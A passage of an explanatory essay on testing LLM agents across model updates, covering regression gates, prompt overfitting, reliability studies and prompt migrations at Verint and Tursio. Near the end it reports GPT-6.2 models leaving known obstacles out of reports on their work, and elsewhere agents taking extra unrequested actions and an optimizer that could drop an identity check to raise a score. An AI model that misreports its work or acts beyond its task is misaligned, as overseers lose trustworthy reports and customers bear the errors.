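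A study this small can show that such failures occur and that grouping the tests makes them easier to see. One example is enough to establish that a program expecting plain JSON will break on Opus 4.5's wrapper. But the study can't show how often updates cause regressions, or rank the models. Five clean runs out of five are compatible with a true failure rate above 40%. The web interface showed no fixed version identifiers, so the researchers couldn't be sure they were testing the same release from one day to the next. They also tested single answers to prompts, not agents that use tools over many steps, and they admit they chose their thresholds by intuition.

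*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) divides the risks differently, listing six for fields such as clinical research: factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability under change, and deliberate misuse. AWS bases approvals on risk. A low-risk change only has to pass automated gates, while a high-risk one also needs approval from an expert and the business owner. The refund shop might need only three groups of risks: money, privacy and tone. It could require that no test run produces an unauthorised refund, but tolerate an occasional stiff reply.

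Zhang tests a gate's effect more directly. *AgentDevel* proposes one change to an agent at a time and compares the old and new versions task by task. On a tool-use benchmark, the third proposed version fixed 42 tasks and broke 28 that had worked. A rule based on the average would have accepted this version for its net gain of 14 tasks, but Zhang's gate rejected it.

Zhang also ran the pipeline without the gate, on a benchmark of website tasks. Without it, successive versions broke 14.8% of working tasks, compared with 3.1% with it, and four releases exceeded Zhang's limit for regressions, compared with none. The second comparison is close to circular, because the gate's purpose is to block releases with many regressions. Each task also counts as a single pass or fail, so some of the apparent regressions will be due to chance. The final agent scored slightly higher on unseen tasks without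 the gate, at 35.0% against 34.2%. The gate didn't produce a better agent on average, but it spared users a series of releases that each broke things they relied on. A business with existing customers may well prefer to use the gate for that reason.

### Fitting the suite instead of the job

A team that edits its prompt until the tests pass may produce an agent that does well only on the tests. This is a serious objection to treating the test suite as the specification. Breunig's remedy, automated prompt search, makes the problem more pressing because software can try far more wordings than a person would.

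Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, measured how much of the gain from optimizing a prompt carries over to new tasks. Their agent searches documents and writes reports with citations. To optimize its prompt they used GEPA, a program in which a language model reads traces of earlier runs, rewrites the prompt and keeps the versions that score well. GEPA had 24 tasks to learn from and 24 selection tasks for choosing among its candidate prompts. The researchers held back another 500 tasks, on topics that appeared in neither set. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score rose by 0.202 on the selection tasks and by 0.079 on the held-out tasks. A team that looked only at the selection tasks would have overstated the gain by a factor of about 2.6.

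Memorisation does not explain the gap, although nearly half of the winning prompt was a list of training questions with their answers. Even on those exact questions, the new prompt gained only 0.090, about the same as on unseen topics. Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to selecting prompts with a noisy grader. Choosing the best of several candidates on a small set favours those that scored well by luck. If seven prompts each have a true pass rate of 80%, the highest score among them on 24 tasks will average about 90%. The same bias arises when someone tries seven wordings by hand and keeps the one with the highest score.

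The tuned prompt in that study was still an improvement, but *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) reports a case where it wasn't. GEPA raised an agent's pass rate on a set of command-line tasks from 62.5% to 70.8%, and the prompt grew from 5 lines to 103, much of it lessons about individual tasks. After the researchers added new tasks, the tuned agent passed 54.5% of the combined set and the untuned one 56.8%. With two runs per task, the 2.3-point gap could easily be chance. But the combined set includes the original tasks, where tuning had helped, so the loss on the new ones alone was probably larger. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi all work for RELAI, whose own optimiser came first in the comparison.

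The standard reply to the objection is to hold some tasks back, as Lumer and colleagues did. The team tunes the prompt on the rest of the suite and judges the result on the held-back tasks. But if the shop has five tasks based on the same broken vase and divides them at random, the held-back part will contain near-copies of tasks the prompt was tuned on. Lumer and colleagues avoided this by keeping each topic entirely within one part, and the shop could do the same with types of complaint.

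An average score on held-out tasks can still mislead if the tasks vary in difficulty. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) found that an optimised harness could raise the overall pass rate but make the agent worse at solving the harder problems, so testers need to break down the results by difficulty as well as by risk.

Held-out tasks also become less informative with repeated use. If a team checks them after every edit and keeps the edits that help, it is tuning on them too. Zhang avoided this by running them once, after development had ended. The agent passed 78.5% of the website tasks it had been developed on and scored 34.2% on the unseen ones. Some of that gap may come from differences in difficulty or scoring, but a team that saw only the first number would have badly misjudged its agent. A team that releases a new prompt every month would need fresh tasks each time to do the same.

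## The views that rely on better models or on feedback from live use

Some people who build agents doubt that writing fresh tasks every month is worth its high cost. Some expect better models to remove most of the failures that prompts and tests now deal with. Others would rather watch what an agent does with real customers and fix what goes wrong.

### Inconsistency as a defect of weak models

Newer models tend to make fewer mistakes, such as a refund agent skipping the identity check in one run out of ten. If this trend continues, a shop that spends months on prompts and tests is working around a defect that its provider will soon fix. This has happened before, as when Anthropic's context resets became useless one model later. *The Return of the Eval*, a 2026 essay whose author builds evaluation systems for clients, describes teams that spent weeks labelling test data until "a single reasoning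 jump made failure modes vanish overnight". By mid-2025, some builders were calling evaluation dead.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide strong evidence for a moderate version of this view in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*. They gave agents 90 incidents in which a large online system had failed, and asked which component caused each failure. Five published agents followed procedures that their designers had partly fixed in code. Three simple harnesses fixed none of the model's calls, and two of them let the model choose what to look at. On three mid-priced models, the simple harnesses ranked the right component first in 65–77% of cases, compared with 16–53% for the published agents. In one case, the decisive clue was in the logs, but a published agent picked a procedure with no step for reading them.

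This counts against fixed workflows when nobody can know the right steps in advance. A refund is different because the shop wants the identity check every time, regardless of how the model assesses the complaint.

The same study measured consistency by running two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, three times on every case. Luna got 32–36% of cases right in some runs and wrong in others, compared with 7–8% for Sol. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2–7 percentage points higher with Sol, so its advantage was mostly in consistently solving cases that Luna solved only some of the time.

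Some of that fall follows from Sol's higher accuracy, since an agent that is nearly always right gets fewer mixed results. Mixed results would be most common if every case were equally hard. An agent with Luna's success rate of 69% would then get them on about 64% of cases over three runs, and one with Sol's 84–87% would get them on 34–40%. Luna's actual share was about half of its maximum and Sol's was about a fifth, so Sol is steadier than its higher accuracy alone would make it.

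However, Luna is a cheap model and Sol a stronger one, so we can't learn much from comparing them about what a company gains by moving from one release to the next. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested older and newer releases of the same models. They wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Their strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four questions correctly four times each, sixteen answers in a row. It rose from 83.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 49.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7% for Fable 5.2.

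These are large gains between neighbouring releases, but a model with a high average can still be far from dependable. The top five models answered 96–98% of single questions correctly, but averaged only 85.8% on the strict score. The test is harder than ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading images. It also involves no tools, so it doesn't measure how often an agent would skip an identity check.

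An upgrade can also reduce reliability. Kelly and colleagues ran the models at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before answering and therefore how much it costs to run. At low effort, GPT-6 Astra's strict score fell 2.5 points to about 81%, while GPT-6.2 Astra's fell at least 18 points to about 74% or less. A company that runs its models at low effort to save money would have made its agents less reliable by upgrading, even though the newer model has the best score in the study.

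Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* reports a similar reversal with agents. On 711 private business workflows, every GPT-5.6 configuration scored below the matching GPT-5.5 one. Among workflows that went from reliable success to reliable failure, two-thirds of the failures came from extra actions, such as creating duplicate records, or from writing a wrong value to a record. Toloka sells evaluation services, and outsiders can't check the result because the workflows are private. Still, a smarter model could plausibly introduce this kind of failure, such as a refund agent finding the right order and then paying twice.

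### The Princeton study of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran the most thorough test of the better-models view. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The researchers used only the 26 airline tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors. They ran every task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it.

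| Dimension | What the researchers did | How they scored it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeated each task under the same conditions | Agreement between runs in outcome, actions and cost |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail | Success rate with the change divided by the rate without it, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Asked the agent after each task how confident it was, from 0 to 100 | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
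| Safety | Had GPT-4o read the traces for broken rules | 1 minus the share of runs with a violation times the average severity |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% could still have a high average.

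Outcome consistency, $C_{\text{out}}$, is the part of consistency that matters most to a customer. It is the average across tasks of $(2\hat p-1)^2$, from the first section, where $\hat p$ is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if the runs split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two.

With so few runs the score comes out too high. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, and some will come out four to one or five to nothing by luck. On average, $K$ runs of a task with true success rate $p$ give

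$$\mathbb{E}\left[(2\hat p-1)^2\right] = (2p-1)^2 + \frac{4p(1-p)}{K}$$

For the coin-flip agent with five runs, that is 0.2. Agent B from the first section, which succeeds at every task 75% of the time, has a true score of 0.25 but would average 0.40. A team can remove the bias by computing $(K\,C_{\text{out}}-1)/(K-1)$, which turns 0.40 back into 0.25.

The consistency figures in this study's preprint were too low, and the final paper corrects them. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's dashboard, the preprint's formula gave a score of 0 to every task without a unanimous result.

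### What improved over 24 months, and what didn't

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of releases while accuracy climbed steadily. The gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA. The dashboard's pages for Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 give the airline results in detail:

| Airline tasks | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
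|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Calibration | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Runs with no rule broken | 35.9% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Calibration, which measures whether an agent that claims 80% confidence succeeds about 80% of the time, improved greatly. Agents also became much better at following rules such as verifying a customer's identity. For a business that handles money, the drop in rule violations may be the most important result in the table, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

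Most of the rise in overall reliability also comes from predictability, which accounts for more than four-fifths of the difference between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5. But the predictability score is affected by accuracy. An agent that always claims 100% confidence gets a predictability score equal to its success rate, so a more accurate agent can score higher without being any better at predicting its own failures. On GAIA, the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures hardly improved, and it got worse in some of the newest models.

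Outcome consistency hardly changed in the table, but the evidence is thin. The dashboard's airline figures fit three runs of each task, not the five that the paper describes. For example, 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 runs. If each task was run three times, seven of the 26 tasks had mixed results with Claude 3 Haiku, six with GPT-5.2 and five with GPT-5.5. A difference of two tasks is too small to show whether consistency improved. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends separating variation between runs, differences between tasks and uncertainty in the estimate for this kind of reason.

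GAIA has more tasks than the airline benchmark and gives clearer evidence. According to Princeton University's page for GPT-5.5, the model's consistency across outcomes, actions and costs is 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on the airline tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors, according to the dashboard. An inaccurate agent can also score high on consistency. In Princeton's GAIA results, the least accurate agent answers 12.9% of the questions correctly and scores 0.84 for outcome consistency, as high as any other agent, because it fails the same questions every time.

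Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a problem, so its runs differ more. They also found that agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. That may be harmless when an agent researches a question, but a refund agent that takes the right actions still breaks the rule if it pays before checking identity.

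The robustness results were mixed. Some models did noticeably worse when GPT-4o reworded the instructions in the style of a hurried customer, with typos and abbreviations. Nearly all coped well with failing tools, but that test was gentle. In the published pseudocode, the software selects 20% of tool calls for a fault, then retries each one itself up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first attempt, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. The agent sees an error only if all three attempts fail, which happens on about 2% of calls. An hour-long outage of a payment service would be a much harder test.

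The study has other limits. It covers two benchmarks with one harness for each, and another harness could give different results. A language model judged the safety violations. In late November 2026 the dashboard still listed the same 15 agents, none newer than May, so it doesn't show whether models released this autumn follow the same pattern.

Bi and colleagues' results suggest that models may have become more consistent. On the airline tasks, the share of tasks with mixed results over three runs was 27% for Claude 3 Haiku and 19% for GPT-5.5. On the diagnosis tasks, it was about a third for Luna and 7–8% for Sol. The two kinds of task are very different, since issuing a refund changes something in the world and diagnosing a failure doesn't. Still, both comparisons are evidence that consistency can improve with capability.

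### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable. They accept this for a model that is always right, since it would also be perfectly consistent. But they say current models are far from always right on realistic tasks, and they expect this to continue because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. Until models are always right, two agents with equal accuracy can differ in reliability as much as agents A and B did in the first section.

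The point about equal accuracy is right, but the point about harder benchmarks is weaker, because a shop's work doesn't get harder when researchers publish new tests. Refunding a broken vase will be the same job in 2028, and a model could become nearly perfect at it while still failing the newest benchmarks. Someone who holds the better-models view can reasonably say that many companies have easy jobs and need only wait for better models.

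How long they would have to wait depends on the number of customers. At 10,000 refund requests a month, an agent that is right 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a month. Better models also make mistakes harder to find, since a team that tries twenty cases with such an agent will usually see none. The trend also describes many releases, while the shop has to decide about one. The next release can be an exception, as GPT-6.2 Astra was at low effort, and the shop would find that out either from a test or from its customers.

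### Logs, customers and taste instead of test suites

Some people defend finding out about problems from customers. The best-known defense is Alex Reibman's essay *Evals are a scam. And we're being gaslit into believing they aren't*. Reibman argues that most teams building AI products need "logging, QA, and taste" instead of evals, or evaluations. QA, or quality assurance, means checking a product before and after customers get it.

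Reibman mainly criticizes companies that sell evaluation software. Their products offer similar features, such as an LLM judge that scores answers for relevance or toxicity, and a vendor can't know what a good answer is for another company's product. In one of Reibman's examples, a company that edits video on instruction would need experienced editors to rank the results, and the editors would disagree about what quality means. An engineer at a voice company told Reibman that the company buys no evaluations because they are too central to its product, and that "our customers let us know" when the AI performs badly.

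Reibman is open in the essay about having a commercial interest. Reibman runs AgentOps, a start-up that raised venture capital to sell evaluations, and the essay ends by announcing an evaluation feature that it predicts will be almost entirely useless. Reibman also observes that customers of evaluation companies mostly end up paying for logging. AgentOps sells monitoring for agents, so the advice to buy logs instead of evaluations doesn't conflict with its interests. *The Return of the Eval* recommends starting with a vendor and describes evaluation work for a client, so its author has an incentive to promote evaluations.

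Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed work without a test set, and there are good reasons for this. Real customers send requests that no test author would invent, and a log records how the agent handled them. If a small company's product changes every week, its test cases may also be out of date before they catch any faults.

A/B testing, reading logs and relying on expert judgment are themselves forms of measurement. An A/B test is an experiment on customers, logs are useful only once somebody has read them and decided which runs failed, and an expert with taste is a grader. Reibman largely agrees, writing that "Evals are QA" and that good teams already have evaluations, which they call product requirements. The essay's other example is a trial in which language models answered surveys in place of consumers. Reibman proposes a more formal evaluation than many vendors' dashboards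 provide, in which people and models answer the same questions and their answers are compared with a chi-squared test, a standard statistical check for whether two sets of answers differ.

*The Return of the Eval* describes a similar compromise. Teams have stopped relying on thousands of labelled examples and now read 20 to 50 real outputs, name the few ways the system breaks, and write a check for each. This is close to the advice of Husain and Shankar, whom Reibman's essay seems to oppose. Both sides think that generic scores are nearly worthless and that somebody who knows the product has to look at what it does.

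### What remains in dispute

They still disagree about whether to test before release and how formal the tests should be. An expert who tries the new version for an afternoon is testing before release, but keeps no record that would let anyone repeat the comparison on the next model. A stored set of tasks with repeated runs and a release gate takes more time and money, but lets others repeat the comparison.

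How formal the testing should be depends partly on the job. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish agents that assist a person from agents that act alone. A programmer who reviews a coding assistant's suggestions will usually discard a bad one, so learning from live use does little harm. But nobody reviews a refund before the money is sent. The right amount of formality also depends on whether people agree on the correct result. If five video editors give five different rankings, a precise pass rate hides their disagreement. People can agree on whether the shop's agent kept to the 100-dollar limit, but they might disagree about the tone of an apology.

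Customer feedback is also biased, because a customer whom the agent wrongly refuses will complain, while one who receives 150 dollars by mistake probably won't. If the shop adjusts its agent only in response to complaints, the agent will drift towards paying too much while complaints fall.

An A/B test avoids that bias if the shop checks a random sample of decisions in each group, but it needs many customers. Suppose the old model makes wrong refund decisions 2% of the time and the new one 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the shop needs to check about 3,800 requests on each version. The new model would make about 115 wrong decisions on its 3,800 requests, nearly 40 more than the old one would have made. A test suite would need as many runs to detect the same difference, but it could finish in a day and wouldn't involve real refunds.

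Time is the greater problem when a provider withdraws a model. A shop with 50 refund requests a day needs five months to collect 7,600 of them, but Anthropic promises only 60 days' notice. After the shutdown, the shop can no longer run the old version for comparison or go back to it if customers complain. A shop that has kept a set of tasks can run the old model on them before the shutdown and save the results.

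## Does a prompt keep working when the model is replaced?

The shop also has to decide which prompt to give the new model. The simplest option is to change the model's name in the harness and leave the prompt alone. The agent might then do at least as well as it did on the old model, because a better model can make up for instructions that don't suit it. Even then, it could do worse than it would with a prompt written for the new model.

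### Sensitivity to wording

In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues reported that changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning could substantially change a model's score. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues report, for example, that labelling answer options with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. If such a small change can affect models so differently, it seems risky to reuse an old model's prompt with its replacement.

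However, Hua and colleagues argue that much of this sensitivity came from crude grading. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 wordings of each prompt. A common way to grade multiple-choice questions ignores what the model writes and checks which option it gives the highest probability. With this method, the accuracy of the small open model Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording. When an LLM judge compared the written answers with the correct ones, accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. On mathematics problems, where rule-based grading software could recognise equivalent expressions, the wording made little difference whether the software or an LLM judge graded the answers.

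But steady averages can hide changes in individual answers. Human graders checked a sample of 50 questions from each benchmark, and only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 wordings. For Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge the share was 86%, so the verdict on 7 of the 50 questions depended on the wording, even though the average barely moved. The models always chose the most likely token, so random sampling doesn't explain the changes. A shop that reworded its prompt could see the same pass rate even though some cases that used to pass now fail.

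The evidence from 2026 is thinner. In the Princeton study, some recent agents did worse when another model reworded their instructions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two models as judges, using two prompts with the same meaning but different wording. One model preferred the same answers under both prompts on 8 of 10 questions and the other on 7 of 10, but ten questions are too few to conclude much. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that using an LLM judge to remove the effect of wording leaves open how sensitive the judge itself is to wording.

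Strict answer matching can be realistic for an agent, because the harness that parses the model's output will also reject a correct answer in the wrong format. Such matching exaggerates how much a model's knowledge depends on wording, but it may fairly measure how often a program that reads the output will break.

### Verint's replacement of Claude 3 Haiku

The most detailed account of a real migration comes from the software company Verint, in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026). Verint runs a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month in six regions, mainly for call-centre staff helping customers. The model receives a question and source documents, and returns an answer with citations in XML, a text format that marks each part with tags. If it can't answer, it sets a flag. The service ran on Claude 3 Haiku, which was approaching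 retirement. Verint says it has to replace a model about once every 12 months.

The team narrowed down the candidates in stages:

| Check | Models dropped |
|---|---|
| Bias, privacy, licence, cost and regional availability | Many, leaving eleven |
| Output follows the XML format | GPT-OSS 20B and 120B |
| Correctness, "I don't know" rate and speed against Claude 3 Haiku | Nova Micro, Nova Lite, Gemma 3 27B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
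| Style, such as avoiding "according to the sources" | Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on |
| Regions, file processing and price | Claude 4.5 Haiku, Nova Pro, Qwen3-235B |

Verint chose Qwen3-32B with reasoning turned off as its main model, and Nova 2 Lite for work that involves files. Qwen3-32B also had trouble with the XML format at first, but adding examples of correct output to the prompt quickly fixed it. Casey and colleagues don't report whether the same examples would have fixed the problem for the two GPT-OSS models.

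The tests used 200 questions from HotpotQA, a public question-answering benchmark, and a smaller internal set of questions about customer-service documents. The paper lists 51 questions in the internal set, but its percentages fit a set of 94. An LLM judge graded the answers, and the team adjusted the results for the judge's errors.

The old prompt carried over well. Eight of the nine models that could follow the format had a higher estimated rate of correct answers than Claude 3 Haiku on both sets. Qwen3-32B was 9.8 percentage points ahead on the internal set (90% interval 4.2 to 16.2) and 6.4 ahead on HotpotQA (2.7 to 10.3). Nova 2 Lite was ahead by nearly 5 points on each.

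Casey and colleagues' written procedure removes a model if its correctness measurably falls. In practice they were stricter, dropping Nova Lite and Gemma 3 because they couldn't be confident that these models were better than the old one. With test sets this small, the stricter rule can reject a model that is just as good as the old one, and they acknowledge that they may have eliminated some candidates unnecessarily.

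The result is encouraging for teams with similar systems, but the system Verint tested is barely an agent. It writes an answer from documents that other software has already found, and doesn't choose tools or plan a sequence of steps. A refund agent's prompt also has to determine when the agent checks an identity and when it pays, and Verint's tests can't show whether instructions like those still work after the model changes. Claude 3 Haiku also came out in March 2024, so a newer model could beat it even with a prompt that suits the newer model poorly.

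### How a prompt optimizer works, and what it added

Verint also tested whether a new prompt would do better than the old one. It tried rewriting the prompt by hand and using automatic optimizers. In *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (Davari, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the usual procedure is a loop:

1. Run the current prompt on a batch of examples with known answers.
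2. Separate the successes from the failures.
3. Give the failures to a language model, which writes a critique of the prompt.
4. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to deal with the critique.
5. Score the new versions, choose a promising one and repeat.

The aim is to find the prompt $x$ with the highest average score for a particular model $M$:

$$Q(M,x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s\big(M(q_i,x),\,a_i\big)$$

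Here $M(q_i,x)$ is the model's output on example $i$, $a_i$ is the correct answer, and $s$ is the grader's score. The optimizer needs a scored test set to separate successes from failures in step 2 and to compare prompts in step 5. Optimizing the score doesn't protect any behaviour that the score leaves out. If the shop's test set contains only refunds the agent should pay, an optimizer could improve the score by deleting the identity check.

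Verint published its results for Nova 2 Lite. The changes are in percentage points, compared with the same model using the old prompt:

| New prompt | Internal set (90% interval) | HotpotQA (90% interval) | "I don't know", internal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, key instructions in capitals | +2.6 (−2.0 to 7.6) | +1.7 (−1.1 to 4.6) | 7.4% |
| By hand, also asking for evidence | +2.0 (−2.3 to 6.5) | 0.0 (−2.7 to 2.6) | 6.4% |
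| Amazon Bedrock's optimizer | +2.5 (−1.6 to 7.0) | −3.3 (−6.6 to −0.1) | 1.1% |
| MIPROv2, tuned on word overlap | +8.0 (3.0 to 13.7) | −0.5 (−4.0 to 3.1) | 7.5% |
| MIPROv2, tuned on the LLM judge | +6.6 (1.7 to 12.2) | −2.2 (−5.9 to 1.4) | 6.4% |

MIPROv2 is an optimizer in DSPy, the framework Breunig recommends. Casey and colleagues conclude that none of the new prompts gave a statistically significant improvement. That isn't quite right for the internal set, where both MIPROv2 intervals lie above zero. But with ten comparisons, about one 90% interval would exclude zero by chance even if no prompt made a difference, and neither gain appeared on HotpotQA.

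Amazon's optimizer slightly lowered the share of internal questions that the model declined, but both MIPROv2 prompts raised it. The model answered "I don't know" to 2.1% of these questions with the old prompt and 6.4% with the prompt in the last row. The training data may partly explain the increase. For half of MIPROv2's training examples, the team had swapped in the wrong documents and made "I don't know" the correct answer, which rewarded cautious prompts. But the two prompts revised by hand raised the rate about as much without such training. Verint prefers a refusal to a confident mistake, but it also wants to avoid refusing too many questions that have an answer.

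Davari and colleagues tuned prompts for GPT-3.5 on five reasoning tasks, then tested them on GPT-4o. On three of the tasks, prompts from a standard optimizer had raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 13 to 37 points over a default prompt, but on GPT-4o they beat the default by only 1 to 3.4 points. Much of the tuning had probably made up for weaknesses in GPT-3.5 that GPT-4o didn't share, since GPT-4o already did much better with the default prompt.

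Running the optimizer again on GPT-4o for 15 rounds lowered accuracy on three of the five tasks, by up to 3.5 points, but raised it by 17 points on a fourth. Davari and colleagues attribute the drops to "instruction loss". The critiques cover only failures, so a rewrite can delete an instruction that was responsible for some of the successes. When they also had a language model study the successes and list what to keep, accuracy rose on all five tasks. The models are old and the tasks are single questions, but a person who rewrites a prompt after reading only complaints could make the same mistake.

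### Tursio's harder migration

Tursio, whose search product turns questions about business data into database queries, had more trouble. It built the product on GPT-4-32k in 2023. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that the old prompts passed every test on that model, but 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview, both later models. The product handles thousands of queries a day, so if the tests resemble real use, a 2% failure rate means dozens of wrong results daily.

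Many of the failures occurred because the old prompts left requirements unstated. GPT-4-32k sorted results by date for questions about a trend "over time", but GPT-4.1 did so only when the prompt included that instruction. OpenAI had warned in its GPT-4.1 guide that the model follows instructions more closely and infers fewer unstated rules. GPT-4.5-preview also added remarks such as "could not find", which Tursio's parser couldn't read.

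Tursio added explicit formatting rules and worked examples to its prompts, which lengthened them from a few lines to about a page. GPT-4.1 then passed every test. The first migration took a couple of months. For later ones, the company assembled 110 test questions based on customers' past use. It runs them on the new model, rewrites only the prompts that fail, and repeats until everything passes. This cut the work to a couple of weeks. Speed matters because OpenAI gave only three months' notice before shutting down GPT-4.5-preview.

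The 100% score on GPT-4-32k may make the later drop look worse than it was. The team had developed its prompts on that model, using the test suite as a safeguard, so the perfect score was partly a result of that process. The same is true of the 100% on GPT-4.1, because the team kept rewriting the prompts until the tests passed. Tripathi and colleagues also don't report the number of tests or whether they repeated them, so chance could account for some of the failures.

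Still, the difference from Verint makes sense, because Verint's answers go to a person, who won't mind if a new model phrases things differently, while Tursio's go to a parser. Each Tursio question also triggers 33 model calls on average, any of which might go wrong. Verint's service did have trouble with the XML format, the one place where software reads the model's output. Two companies are too few to establish a rule, but an agent is closer to Tursio's product because software reads every tool call it makes.

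Tursio needed longer prompts for GPT-4.1, but newer models don't always need them. A year later, Anthropic and OpenAI were getting equal or better results from their newest models after shortening their prompts.

### Why an old prompt can favour the old model

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured how much of a new model's benefit depends on people changing their prompts. They asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target image by writing at least ten prompts for an image generator. Some people used DALL-E 2 and others the newer DALL-E 3, without knowing which they had. The DALL-E 3 group produced closer matches and wrote prompts that were 24% longer. The researchers then ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts on DALL-E 3, which let them split the improvement into two parts:

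$$\underbrace{Q(\text{new},x_{\text{old}})-Q(\text{old},x_{\text{old}})}_{\text{better model, same prompts}}+\underbrace{Q(\text{new},x_{\text{new}})-Q(\text{new},x_{\text{old}})}_{\text{same model, better prompts}}$$

The better model, DALL-E 3, accounted for about 51% of the gain, and better prompts accounted for the rest. These longer prompts gave no clear benefit on DALL-E 2, so people had adapted to what DALL-E 3 could do. A third group used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without telling them, and the rewriting removed 58% of the gain. GPT-4 often added details or changed the meaning, and it had no score for how closely the image matched the target.

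The even split is uncertain, because the reported p-value for the effect of better prompts implies a 95% interval from less than a tenth of the total gain to most of it. The study also covers only one change of image generator, in 2023. A person trying to match a picture can see the result and adjust the prompt, but a company's prompt stays the same until somebody edits it. So the 49% figure shouldn't be applied to agents, though the same method of splitting the gain works for any model.

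A team that tests two models under its existing prompt measures only the first part. That comparison favours the old model, because the team chose the prompt by trying wordings on that model and keeping the ones that worked. Invented pass rates for the refund agent show how this can mislead:

| | Old prompt | Prompt revised for the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | 77% |
| New model | 78% | 86% |

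With the old prompt, the new model scores 2 points lower than the old one, so the shop would keep the old model. When each model has a suitable prompt, the new model scores 6 points higher. The shop should make this comparison on held-out tasks to avoid overestimating the new model.

The comparison under the old prompt is still useful, since it predicts what will happen if the provider's deadline arrives before anyone has revised the prompt. It also makes Verint's result more convincing, because the replacements beat Claude 3 Haiku using essentially Haiku's own prompt. The rejections of Nova Lite and Gemma 3 are less convincing, because either model might have passed with a prompt written for it.

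### An omission in GPT-6.2 and its repair

A new model can need new instructions, as OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026 shows. On most of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, the two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. However, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two tests they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. For example, an agent might report that a job is done without mentioning that a file it needed was missing. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, added instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

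The case gives some support to both the design view and the testing view. A test showed that a more capable model had become worse at one thing, and changing the prompt fixed much of the problem. Live feedback would probably have been slow to reveal it, because a user who reads only the final report can't tell what is missing.

The repair applies to Codex, so a company that runs the same model in its own harness has to write and test its own instructions. Suppose the payment service times out and the refund agent tells the customer that everything is settled. The shop may never have told its agent to report failed steps, because the previous model did so anyway. Yang and colleagues found that unstated requirements like this one are most at risk in a model update.

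### Which instructions are likely to carry over

No study discussed here has measured which kinds of lines in an agent's prompt keep working after a change of model, so what follows is inference from the cases above. Plain descriptions of the task should transfer best. For example, "A person must approve refunds over 100 dollars" describes the shop's policy, and any model that follows instructions well can use it. Verint's prompt was mostly of this kind, with instructions to answer only from the sources and follow a set format.

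Workarounds for one model's habits are less likely to transfer. Suppose the old model escalated every angry customer, so the shop added "NEVER escalate because a customer is upset" to the prompt. A new model without that habit doesn't need the line, and one that follows instructions more literally might fail to escalate an upset customer who has threatened to sue. Davari and colleagues' tuned prompts kept only small gains on GPT-4o, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Verint saw some evidence that capital letters helped Nova 2 Lite, so they aren't always a sign of a workaround.

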